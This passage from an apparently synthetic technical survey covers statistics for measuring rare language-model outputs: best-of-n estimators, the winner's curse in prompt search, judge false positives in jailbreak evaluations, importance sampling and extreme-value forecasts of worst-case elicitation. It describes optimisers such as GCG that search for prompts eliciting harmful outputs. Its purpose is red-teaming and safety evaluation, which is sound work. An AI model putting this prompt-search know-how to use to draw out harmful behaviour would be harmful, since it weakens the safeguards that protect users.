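| Average | | 0.594 | 0.672 |

The plug-in estimate is too low on average because best-of-n success is a concave function of p, so overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. The stricter score, which requires all n samples to succeed, is a convex function of p, so its plug-in estimate is too high on average.

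The group estimate is unbiased but can be noisy. When n = M, for example, there is only one group, so the estimate is always 0 or 1. A tester should therefore draw many more samples than the n of interest. When n is larger than M, no unbiased estimator exists, because the average of any estimate based on M samples is a polynomial in p of degree at most M. The true value, 1 − (1 − p)^n, has degree n, so the two can't be equal for every p.

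To go beyond M, a tester needs an assumption about how p varies across targets. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, fit a mixture of beta distributions to the success counts of all the targets together. They predicted scores for 60 attempts from five samples per task and compared the predictions with estimates from 80 samples. One test averaged the errors for two scores, the chance that all 60 attempts succeed and the mean of best-of-1 to best-of-60 success. On 3,600 science questions, the average error was 1.4 percentage points, against 13.7 for the plug-in estimate. On sets of 30 mathematics problems, it was 4.8 against 12.9, but the 95% intervals on one such set were 25 to 30 points wide. Tironi and colleagues recommend the group estimate whenever M is at least n.

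### Repeated draws must be different attempts

The formulas for intervals and best-of-n success require each sample to be a new draw from the model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that part of their own experiment didn't meet this requirement. They were comparing a method that altered the prompt for every attempt with one that used a fixed prompt. The model ran at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so the fixed prompt's 100 draws were in effect one attempt repeated 100 times. Outputs differed only because of tiny numerical differences from the way the computer grouped its work. Reading the stored responses didn't reveal the fault, because each one did come from the model. They reran the whole experiment at temperature 1 for both methods.

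Such copies can make a result look far more certain than it is. If 100 independent samples contain no successes, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is about 3%, but if the 100 samples are copies of one failed attempt, the bound is 95%.

As a simple check, Zhang and colleagues recommend dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of draws. In their corrected main tests, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1. A low ratio is only a warning, because a filter that blocks a request may return the same refusal every time. The check is also of little use for short outputs, since a hundred independent four-bit outputs can contain at most 16 distinct strings. For such outputs, the tester has to verify the temperature and seed handling directly.

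Another mistake is to count test cases as attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises using the group estimate with M set to the number of test cases for a single program. Whether one program passes one of ten test cases gives no information about how nine more programs would do.

### The winner looks better than it is

A search that compares prompts by sampling favours those that got lucky. Suppose a tester draws 50 samples from each of 100 prompts, each with a true success rate of 2%. A typical prompt has one success. The top-scoring prompt has three successes in 17% of repetitions of this experiment, four in 56%, and five or more in 27%. It averages 4.2 successes, an estimated success rate of 8.3%, although its true rate is the same as that of the other 99 prompts.

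An ordinary confidence interval doesn't protect against this. The exact 95% interval for four successes in 50 starts at 2.2%, just above the true value, so the winner's interval misses the true value in 83% of repetitions. The 95% guarantee applies to a prompt that the tester chose before seeing its samples.

The usual remedy is to discard the samples that selected the winner and score it on fresh ones. With 500 fresh samples, the winner would have about ten successes, giving an interval of roughly 1% to 4%. The tester needs no correction when each prompt's probability can be computed exactly, because those scores have no sampling error.

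Testing the chosen prompt on fresh samples corrects its estimated success rate, but the search may still have chosen the wrong prompt. If one of 100 prompts has a success probability of 0.10 and the other 99 have 0.02, choosing the prompt with the most successes in 50 samples each finds the better one only about 60% of the time. It helps to score the ten best prompts again on a second batch of samples and choose among those. The winner's success rate then has to be estimated on a third batch, because the second was used to select it.

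*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in optimisers that rewrite the instructions for a task. The luck here came mainly from the choice of test questions, but the arithmetic is similar. The study tested GEPA, which uses a language model to study failures and propose new instructions. It compared GEPA's validation scores with accuracy on 600 questions GEPA had never used. On a question-classification task with 16 validation questions, the validation scores rose by 38.8 percentage points, while accuracy on the unused questions rose by 19.2. On a banking-query task, the figures were 18.8 and 1.2. With 256 validation questions, the two improvements differed by at most three points.

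Hu and Tang then tried a low-compute correction on simpler optimisers that kept any rewrite with a better score. They scored the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as a typical gain, so confirming a small improvement would take a few hundred questions.

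If fresh samples are too expensive, the tester can split the existing ones, choose the best prompt on one part and score it on the other. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeats such splits many times over a fixed shortlist of prompts and averages the scores. Different splits may select different prompts, so the average measures how well the rule for choosing from the shortlist performs, not how well any one prompt does.

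Reusing the selection data is safe for one purpose, testing whether a later candidate beats the winner. The winner's inflated score makes the later candidate look worse by comparison, so it doesn't lead to false claims of improvement. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) proves this for 0-or-1 scores, provided the tester fixed the candidates without using the selection data.

### When the judge is wrong

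A short program can check whether an output is a balanced bracket sequence. When success depends on meaning, the tester relies on a judge, whose mistakes are part of every count. Chouldechova and colleagues relate the rate that a judge records to the true rate p:

recorded rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it accepts.

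Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true success rate of 0.5 and a judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge records a success rate of 0.60 for one model and 0.46 for the other because its mix of false positives and false negatives differs between them. These figures imply a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.90 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.30 on the first model, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the second. A comparison can therefore be unfair even when the judge is equally accurate on both models.

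Chouldechova and colleagues also collect cases in which a judge's errors depended on the model or the method. Two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Gibberish prompts may make a model produce confused text, which some judges accept as success. One judge accepted outputs containing only an end-of-text marker. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and method.

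Error rates also have no clear meaning until the tester defines success. In one published set of ten political requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one that would clearly break the company's policy if the model complied. Zhang and colleagues compared two judges on the same outputs, and the success rates differed by up to 40 percentage points.

Judge error matters most when successes are rare. If the true success rate p is 0.001, a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.01 labels about 99% of outputs correctly. But the recorded rate is 0.0009 + 0.0100 = 0.0109, about 11 times the true rate, and 92% of the recorded successes are false.

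If this judge's mistakes are independent, they have these effects on best-of-n success:

| True p | n | True best-of-n success | Recorded best-of-n success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.095 | 0.665 |
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 0.395 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

In the last row the errors hardly matter, because 50 samples usually contain several real successes and the judge has to label only one of them correctly. This may explain why two studies of attacks on safety training reached different conclusions. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a method that relies on many attempts had the highest success rate before a correction for false positives and the lowest after it. Beyer and colleagues corrected their own results in a similar way and found that repeated sampling was often less affected than a single greedy output, because most of their successful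 runs contained several real successes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several recorded successes for each target instead of stopping at the first. If half of all recorded successes are real and the errors are independent, the chance that five recorded successes are all false is about 3%. But errors on outputs from the same prompt are probably not independent, so the true chance is likely higher.

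An optimiser can also choose a prompt because the judge wrongly accepts its outputs. Suppose one prompt has a p of 0.02 and the usual FPR of 0.01, while another never succeeds but produces outputs that the judge wrongly accepts 5% of the time. The recorded rates are 2.8% and 5%, so the optimiser keeps the prompt that never succeeds. Fresh samples don't help, because the judge will make the same mistakes on them. The tester needs a different judge or a person to read the outputs.

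If the error rates are known, solving the formula for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from the study of medical tests:

p = (recorded rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes this correction for language model judges, with error rates estimated from a set of outputs that the tester has labelled correctly. The correction works well when successes are common and the judge is good. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when TPR − FPR is small, and that using one set of error rates for several models can bias the comparison between them.

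Rare successes are hard to measure even with a good judge. In the example with p = 0.001, correcting the recorded rate of 0.0109 with the true error rates gives 0.001. But if the tester estimates the FPR as 0.012 instead of 0.010, the corrected rate is negative. Even 1,000 labelled failures would leave a standard error of 0.003 on the FPR, three times p.

Checking the recorded successes by hand is then more practical. In 10,000 samples, this judge would record about 109 successes, and a reader could pick out the nine or so real ones without knowing the FPR. The count would still miss the roughly one in ten real successes that the judge rejected.

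## Outputs too rare to sample

Finding a prompt that produces an output proves that the output is possible but does not show how often it will occur in use. Jones and colleagues point out that optimisation can mislead a tester by finding cases too rare to come up in practice, or by missing a behaviour because it searched the wrong kind of input or stopped short of the best prompt.

### Probability over a population of prompts

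To say how often an output occurs, a tester has to specify which prompts the model will receive. Let D(z) be the probability that the next prompt is z, and J(z) the success probability of that prompt. The probability of the target in use is then

P = Σ_z D(z) × J(z)

Under greedy decoding, J(z) is either 0 or 1, so all the randomness comes from the prompt, and P is the total probability of the prompts that lead to the target.

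In the first section's greedy example, each bit of a six-bit prompt is 1 with probability 0.1, and any prompt with at least four ones leads to 1111, so P is 0.00127. The fifteen prompts with exactly four ones account for 96% of this probability. An optimiser that maximised the success probability under sampling would return the prompt 111111, which accounts for less than 0.1%.

A tester could estimate P by drawing prompts from the population and counting successes. If P = 10^-9, the tester would need about three billion prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the target at least once, by the rule of three.

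### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws prompts from a different distribution, the proposal q, under which the target is common. It then corrects for the change by weighting each success:

P = E_{z∼q}[ (D(z) / q(z)) × s(z) ]

Here s(z) is 1 if the prompt leads to the target and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the average of the weighted successes over all draws. It is right on average as long as q gives some probability to every successful prompt in the population.

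Suppose the tester flips a fair coin for each of the six bits, so that q(z) is 1/64 for every prompt. A prompt with four ones has D(z) = 0.1^4 × 0.9^2 = 0.000081, which gives it a weight of 0.00518. The weights for five and six ones are 0.000576 and 0.000064. If 100 draws contain 23 prompts with four ones, ten with five and one with six, the estimate is

(23 × 0.00518 + 10 × 0.000576 + 1 × 0.000064) / 100 ≈ 0.00125

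The typical error with 100 draws is 17% of the true value. If the tester instead drew 100 prompts from the population itself, none would succeed 88% of the time, and reaching the same accuracy would take about 27,000 prompts.

The method works badly when the search behind the proposal misses a region of successful prompts. Suppose the tester builds the proposal around the optimiser's best prompt, 111111, by making each bit 1 with probability 0.99. Nearly every draw is a success, but 87% of runs with 100 draws contain no prompt with four ones. The estimate in those runs is typically about 0.000055, which is 23 times too low, and a 95% interval calculated from the draws has an upper limit near 0.0001. Most of the other runs contain one prompt with four ones. Its weight is 0.84, which raises the estimate to about 0.0085, nearly seven times too high. The estimates average out to the right answer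 across runs, but hardly any single run comes close to it. If the proposal gave prompts with four ones zero probability, the estimate would converge on a wrong value as the number of draws grew.

### Low probability estimation

Webb and colleagues studied this kind of problem for image classifiers in 2019. Wu and Hilton defined it for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* as estimating the chance that a random prompt makes a chosen token the top prediction. They named it low probability estimation.

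Wu and Hilton used three small transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight populations of prompts between 21 and 34 tokens long. The populations included strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code, random English words, random Spanish words, and a pattern of the form "A for …, R for …" with random words in the gaps. In every population, each token was independent of the others. They ran about 4.3 billion random prompts per model and population to get reference values, then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5.

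Each method had a budget of roughly 65,536 model calls. With that budget, ordinary sampling finds no example of a token with probability 10^-7 more than 99% of the time. Wu and Hilton tested four alternatives:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses the gradient to raise the probability of prompt tokens that tend to increase the target's score. The proposal still treats positions as independent, so it misses effects that depend on combinations of tokens.
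- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) makes a prompt's probability under the proposal proportional to D(z) × exp(target's score / T), where T is a tuned temperature. It draws such prompts by a random walk that changes one token at a time, with gradient-guided suggestions adapted from GCG.
- Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) works on activations, the numbers inside the model from which it computes its final scores. It splits each prompt's activations into a part along one direction that matters for the target and a remainder, then pairs every part with every remainder.
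- Gaussian Logit Difference fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and reads off the chance that the target comes out on top.

MHIS turns a prompt search into an estimator. Ordinary GCG returns a prompt but not the probability of returning it, so a tester cannot compute D(z)/q(z). The random walk in MHIS has a known long-run distribution, apart from a constant that the tester can estimate from the same draws.

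Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) can estimate the probability of a target output even when no sampled prompt produces it. It splits each prompt's final activation into two parts and recombines them across prompts, so n prompts give n² synthetic combinations, and 65,536 prompts give 4.3 billion. If the two parts are independent and contribute equally to the target, estimating a probability of 10^-8 takes about 10,000 prompts instead of 100 million. Pairing doesn't help if only one part matters, and the estimate is biased if the parts are not independent.

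Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. With r as the true probability divided by the estimate,

loss = r − ln r − 1

A perfect estimate scores 0. One that is ten times too low scores 6.7, and one that is ten times too high scores 1.4. An estimate of zero makes the loss infinite, and the importance samplers often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore passed every estimate x from ITGIS, MHIS and QLD through a formula a × x^c + b before scoring it, choosing a, b and c to fit the known answers for the other tokens in the group. The table shows average losses over the eight populations:

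| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The importance samplers did best on average, with ITGIS ahead on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The ranking also depended heavily on the type of prompt. On the four-layer model, MHIS scored 0.55 and ITGIS 2.30 on the "A for …" pattern (lower is better), but on Spanish words ITGIS scored 1.66 and MHIS 2.19. The budget somewhat favoured the samplers because it did not count the backward passes they need for gradients.

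Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD because importance sampling is at least as hard as finding a successful prompt. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. We can estimate the probability of a chosen hash by treating the outputs as random, even though finding an input that produces it is infeasible.

### Scoring the raw estimates

The formula cannot be fitted in real use because fitting it requires the true probabilities, and an auditor who knew those would not need an estimator. Parulekar and Liu (2026) make this objection in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and repeat the comparison with unadjusted estimates. They also fixed a bug in the public code for QLD, which improved QLD's results.

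Their replacement is the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. For a true probability P and an estimate P̂, it is

loss = P^(α−2) × ∫ from P to P̂ of (t − P) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The setting α controls how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula gives the Itakura–Saito loss. With α = 1.5 and ε = 0, it simplifies to 2(√r + 1/√r − 2), so a tenfold error in either direction gives a loss of 2.96.

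Parulekar and Liu also introduce an estimator based on multilevel splitting, which turns one very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. Their version, GA-AMLS, works on activations rather than prompts:

1. Start with 2,000 activation vectors from random prompts, and score each by how far the target token's score is above or below the highest competing score.
2. Set a threshold that about 40% of the vectors pass, and discard the rest.
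3. Copy survivors until there are 2,000 vectors again, then move each one at random in 900 small steps, rejecting any step that falls below the threshold.
4. Repeat with higher thresholds until the target token wins, and multiply the shares that passed at each level.

Since 0.4^23 is about 10^-9, roughly 23 levels are enough for the rarest targets. The random moves follow a heavy-tailed distribution that Parulekar and Liu fitted to real activations, so the result is a probability under that distribution. Some of the vectors may not correspond to any prompt.

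These are the average losses with α = 1.5, for targets between 10^-9 and 10^-5:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 |

The importance samplers did best in the earlier comparison but come last in this one because they often return zero. At the ε used here, the penalty for a zero estimate is about 30 when the target's probability is 10^-9 and about 3,400 when it is 10^-5. The fitted formula in the earlier comparison favors methods whose estimates rise and fall with the true probabilities, even if the estimates are far off. The raw score measures the accuracy of the number an auditor would report.

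The choice of α also changes which method wins. With α = 2, which penalizes underestimates more, QLD beats GA-AMLS on all three models, with a loss of 7.9 against 670 on the one-layer model. QLD tends to overestimate, which this loss penalizes lightly. A developer who worries more about missing a danger than about a false alarm could reasonably prefer QLD.

None of the methods is accurate in absolute terms. A tester who guessed 10^-7 for every target in this range would be wrong by at most a factor of 100, so the loss at α = 1.5 would be at most 16.2, lower than every average in the table. But this guess requires knowing the range, and a few very bad estimates inflate the averages. GA-AMLS scored 6.2 on one type of Python prompt with the one-layer model, but 273 on hexadecimal strings with the two-layer model. In a small check on hexadecimal strings, replacing the heavy-tailed distribution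 with a bell curve raised the share of estimates at least 1,000 times too low from 8% to 92%, which suggests the fitted distribution is the main weakness.

The reference values are uncertain too. A token with probability 10^-9 should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so its reference value has a relative error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest appearances, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model at α = 1.5, although it kept its lead among tokens that appeared between 50 and 200 times. GA-AMLS also took far more computation. On the two-layer model, one estimate took 408 seconds, compared with 132 for MHIS, 72 for ITGIS and 1.3 for QLD. These results cover only single tokens, greedy decoding and very small models, so they are weak evidence of how well the methods would work on whole answers from a current system.

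### When the output is rare for one prompt

Importance sampling can also estimate a small J(z) for a fixed prompt. The tester draws outputs y from a proposal q(y | z) and weights each success by P(y | z)/q(y | z). The ideal proposal would produce only successes, in proportion to their probability under the original model, but sampling from it directly is infeasible. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026) instead alter a model's internal activations so that it produces harmful outputs more often. In one version, the altered model generates the first few tokens and the original model generates the rest. This keeps the proposal closer to the original model, so the weights vary less.

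Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, uses a proposal to obtain a lower bound instead of an estimate. Its summary of *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page says that the propensity bound (PRBO) limits from below how often and how much a model's responses meet a written criterion. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) describes the two parts of the calculation: a score for how well a response from the proposal meets the criterion, and a correction for how likely the original model is to give that response compared with the proposal. If the score is the logarithm of a utility U, the bound is

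log J(z) ≥ E_{y∼q}[ log U(y) + log P(y | z) − log q(y | z) ]

This follows from the importance sampling formula, J(z) = E_{y∼q}[U(y) × P(y | z)/q(y | z)], because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms.

In the counting model, a prompt with three ones gives each of the balanced bracket strings, 0011 and 0101, a probability of 0.0492, so J is 0.098. A proposal that produces each string half the time gives a bound of 0.0492/0.5 = 0.098, which is exact. A proposal that produces only 0011 gives a bound of 0.0492, half the true value. Missing a group of successful outputs lowers the bound but leaves it valid. With a 0-or-1 utility, however, a proposal that fails even once in a thousand outputs gives a bound of zero, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The utility must therefore be graded, or the proposal must never fail.

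Transluce uses the bound to train investigator models. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce explains that when a behaviour is very rare, this training has almost no reward to learn from. With PRBO, the reward rises as the proposal's high-scoring responses become more likely under the target model, even before the target model produces one. Transluce trained investigators with PRBO to write realistic prompts for open models, including Llama and Qwen. The bound applies to J(z) for the prompt the investigator wrote, not to P.

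### Forecasting from ordinary queries

Jones and colleagues sample queries from the population and use no optimiser. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled response shows the behaviour, and forecast the highest such probability among many more queries. A test with 1,000 queries may produce no failure, yet show that some queries are much more likely to cause one than others.

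The forecast uses a transformed score for each query:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory describes the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the share S(ψ) of queries that score above ψ falls exponentially once ψ is large, so that

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in n exceeds is then

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

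and the matching elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))). In practice this means that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the fitted line puts −log p at 16 for the top query in 100 and at 8 for the top query in 1,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.0000001 and 0.0003. The forecast for the top query in 10,000 is then −log p = 4, or a probability of 0.018. For the top query in 100,000 it is 2, or a probability of 0.135.

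To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. They forecast from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the results with what happened in much larger sets, usually of 10,000 to 90,000. In most tests the behaviour was one fixed answer or a keyword within it, because the model's token probabilities give the chance of that directly. The baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so that 1 means a factor of ten:

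| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.67 | 2.37 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.29 | 2.52 |

An error of 1.67 means the forecast is off by a factor of about 47, so single forecasts of worst-query risk are rough. They improve with more data. For sets of 10,000 queries, the error fell from 2.15 with 100 test queries to 1.29 with 1,000. The baseline's forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method, and a low forecast can falsely reassure a developer. The baseline did worst on behaviour frequency, where a modest error in the highest scores becomes a huge error in the share of queries that pass a threshold.

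Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which any response containing the relevant keyword counted, sampling 100 to 500 responses per query. Their forecasts of whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5 were correct in 75% of cases. In another test, they generated 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants and forecast the highest probability that a model would choose a power-seeking or similarly undesirable answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline.

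The forecasts can also help a tester decide which model should write the prompts in a search. Jones and colleagues compared a cheap model with one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per query. The forecasts were right about which model would find the higher elicitation probability in 63% of settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two models' elicitation probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

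All these forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. This held in the experiments because Jones and colleagues drew the small and large sets from the same pool, but real users change their habits and attackers adapt to the model. Even a small change in the population of queries can have a large effect on a rare output. In the greedy counting model, if the chance that each prompt bit is 1 rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the probability of 1111 increases about 13-fold, from 0.00127 to 0.017, with no change to the model.

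## Ranking a found prompt among all possible prompts

The best six-bit prompt for balanced brackets succeeds less than one time in ten, so a low score doesn't by itself mean that a search failed. Prompt rank and regret judge the search by comparing the prompt it found with the ones it could have found:

rank = 1 + the number of allowed prompts with a higher J

regret = the highest J of any allowed prompt − the J of the found prompt

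For the target 1111 in the counting model, the best 42 of the 64 six-bit prompts compare as follows:

| Ones in the prompt | Number of prompts | J | Rank | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.781 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.452 | 2 | 0.329 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.239 | 8 | 0.542 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.112 | 23 | 0.669 |

The six prompts with five ones share rank 2 because this definition gives tied prompts the best place in their group. Some software averages the places instead, which would give each of them rank 4.5.

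Computing a found prompt's rank requires scoring every allowed prompt, since any unscored prompt might be better. Computing its regret requires only the best score, but outside simple cases like this one, the only sure way to find that score is also to score every allowed prompt. The optimiser's records are not enough for either measure because they cover only the prompts it tried.

### Two models with 64 prompts

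Baker and colleagues ran a comparison in which they knew the rank of every prompt. They trained two small transformers on binary sequences, computed J exactly for four-bit outputs, and scored all 64 six-bit prompts.

The first transformer, called Beta–Bernoulli, approximates the counting model. The second, called a reinforced urn, learned from sequences in which the chance of each token depends on the one before it. Its ideal rule counts moves between tokens:

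P(next is y | current is u) = (0.5 + earlier moves from u to y) / (1 + earlier moves from u)

For example, after 010101 the current token is 1, and both earlier 1s were followed by 0, so the next token is 0 with probability 2.5/3, or 0.833.

The tests used the bracket and frequency utilities from the first section and a third called reverse cross-entropy, which scores each output by the logarithm of its probability under a chosen source, such as a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.6. The highest-scoring output for that coin is 1111, so a model maximizes this utility by always producing the source's most probable output, not by imitating the source. The tests covered 20 targets on the first model and 31 on the second, many of them closely related.

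### Posterior Prefix Tuning

Baker and colleagues compared GCG with their own method, Posterior Prefix Tuning (PPT). PPT relies on a fact about ideal predictors of coin flips. Such a predictor acts as a weighted mixture of coins, each with its own probability p of giving a 1. The weights before any data are the prior, and a prompt changes them into the posterior. If μ(p) is the mean utility of outputs from coin p, then J(z) is the average of μ(p) over the posterior for prompt z. PPT looks for a prompt that shifts the weight towards coins with a high μ(p):

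1. Run the transformer 5,000 times with no prompt, for 2,000 tokens each. The share of ones in each run is a sample from the transformer's implied prior.
2. Describe the prompt by a single number α, the probability that each of its m tokens is a 1.
3. Weight each sampled coin by the chance that it would produce a prompt drawn this way, W(p) = [αp + (1 − α)(1 − p)]^m.
4. Compute the weighted covariance between μ(p) and the slope of log W(p) with respect to α. This is the gradient of the weighted mean utility, so a positive value means that α should rise. Adjust α and repeat.
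5. Convert the final α into a hard prompt, meaning one made of real tokens. Round m × α down and up, and keep whichever number of ones gives the better weighted mean.

Suppose the first step returned only three coins, with p = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the target is 1111, so that μ(p) = p^4. At α = 0.5 and m = 6, the coins have equal weights and the mean utility is 0.240. The slopes of log W are −9.6, 0 and 9.6, and their covariance with μ is 2.10, so α rises. At α = 0.9, the third coin has 95% of the weight and the mean utility is 0.627. At α = 1, the mean utility is 0.639 and the hard prompt is 111111.

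The sampling in the first step is called predictive Monte Carlo. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, checked it on a transformer trained on coin flips, where the coins' biases were uniformly distributed. The sampled biases closely followed the uniform distribution when there was no prompt, and the exact posterior after a prompt of five ones and 27 zeros.

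PPT estimates μ(p) from one sampled output per coin. A variant, PPT-RB, uses an exact formula for μ(p), which removes the sampling noise but works only when such a formula exists. If a judge model scores the outputs, only plain PPT applies. For the urn, a table of move probabilities replaces α, and the last step builds a prompt whose moves match the table as closely as possible.

After the sampling, the search makes no further calls to the transformer, and the same samples can be reused for every utility. But the method requires the model to behave like a mixture of simple sources, which Baker and colleagues expect real language models to do "at best loosely".

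### Ranks beside scores

The results depended on the model, the utility and the prompt length. Each figure in this selection is a mean over ten seeds, and a higher score is better:

| Model and target | GCG, 6 bits: score (rank) | PPT-RB, 6 bits: score (rank) | GCG, 50 bits | PPT-RB, 50 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta–Bernoulli, brackets | 0.10 (3.0) | 0.10 (1.0) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Beta–Bernoulli, 60% ones | −0.08 (4.0) | −0.08 (11.0) | −0.06 | −0.07 |
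| Beta–Bernoulli, 80% ones | −0.04 (1.0) | −0.04 (1.0) | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| Urn, source that repeats the last token 90% of the time | −2.19 (11.0) | −1.17 (1.3) | −1.72 | −0.53 |
| Urn, 70% ones | −0.08 (13.2) | −0.07 (14.4) | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Urn, 100% ones | −0.20 (16.5) | −0.04 (1.0) | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Urn, brackets | 0.29 (12.3) | 0.59 (1.0) | 0.61 | 0.01 |

The order of the methods reversed most sharply on brackets with the urn. At six bits, PPT-RB found the best prompt on every seed, while GCG's regret averaged 0.30. At 50 bits, GCG scored 0.61, while all four versions of PPT scored between 0.014 and 0.021.

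Under the urn's ideal rule, the prompt 010101 has a J of 0.583, close to the 0.59 that Baker and colleagues found for the best prompt on the trained model. At 50 bits, the alternating prompt that ends in 1 has a J of about 0.93, because the model continues the pattern with 0101. The alternating prompt that ends in 0 has a J of only about 0.017, because the likely continuation is then 1010. PPT's scores match what this second prompt would give, so PPT may have failed so badly because it found the alternating pattern but ended it on the wrong bit.

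Baker and colleagues report another possible cause, a fall in the effective sample size from about 22% of the 5,000 samples at six bits to 7% at 50. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as the weighted ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because for a source that repeats the last token only 10% of the time, the effective sample size at 50 bits was just 3%, and PPT-RB still beat GCG, with a difference of −0.61 to −1.48.

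The loss to GCG on 80% ones probably has a different cause, the weighting formula. When α is above 0.5, W(p) rises with p, so the coins with the highest p get the most weight. A real prompt with 80% ones gives the most weight to coins near 80%. PPT therefore has to use a moderate α to avoid overshooting, and the hard prompt made from that α contains too few ones. The same flaw did no harm on the Beta–Bernoulli bracket target. The best α there is 0.5, which leaves the prior unchanged and gives a weighted mean of only 0.047, but rounding still produces a prompt with three ones, whose actual J is 0.098.

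### How strong the GCG baseline was

GCG started from one random prompt per seed. It flipped one bit at a time and stopped when none of the flips chosen using the gradient raised J, whereas the published version keeps moving. A search that stops this way can get stuck. For example, under the urn's ideal rule, 101011 has a J of 0.339 on brackets and none of its six single-bit flips raises it, but 010101 has a J of 0.583. PPT also had one random start per seed, but restarts would probably have helped GCG more at six bits, where there are few prompts where it can get stuck.

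The best of ten different prompts drawn at random from the 64 has an expected rank of 65/11, or about 5.9, and ties can only improve it. GCG's mean rank was worse than this random baseline on 23 of the 31 urn targets, so PPT's advantage over GCG on six-bit urn prompts is weak evidence that PPT is a strong optimiser. PPT's mean ranks of 1 to 3 on most of those targets are good even without that comparison.

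GCG could also take more forward passes than solving the problem exactly. Each step scores the current prompt and up to six flips, each over 16 outputs, which takes up to 7 × 16 = 112 forward passes. The limit of twelve steps allows up to 1,344, while scoring all 64 prompts takes 64 × 16 = 1,024. Most runs probably stopped well before the limit, but one enumeration gives all the probabilities needed to compute J for every utility, so it would have solved all the six-bit targets on a model at once.

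PPT's sampling took 5,000 × 2,000 = 10 million forward passes per model. For six-bit prompts, that much sampling is useful only as a test with known answers. For 50-bit prompts, a GCG run can take up to 100 × 51 × 16 = 81,600 passes, so the sampling takes about as many passes as 120 of the longest GCG runs. PPT therefore saves computation only when there are many targets or seeds.

Baker and colleagues also ran versions of PPT and PPT-RB that sampled from the exact prior instead of the transformer's implied one. In the six-bit bracket results on the urn, these versions scored 0.38 and 0.33, against 0.54 and 0.59 for the ordinary versions, which is puzzling because using the exact prior should have been an advantage. The effective sample size varied between seeds for exact-prior PPT-RB but was the same to two decimals on all ten seeds for ordinary PPT-RB, which suggests that the ten ordinary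 runs shared one batch of samples. If so, PPT-RB's perfect record shows that it works from different starting points, but not that it would work with a different batch.

### What rank hides

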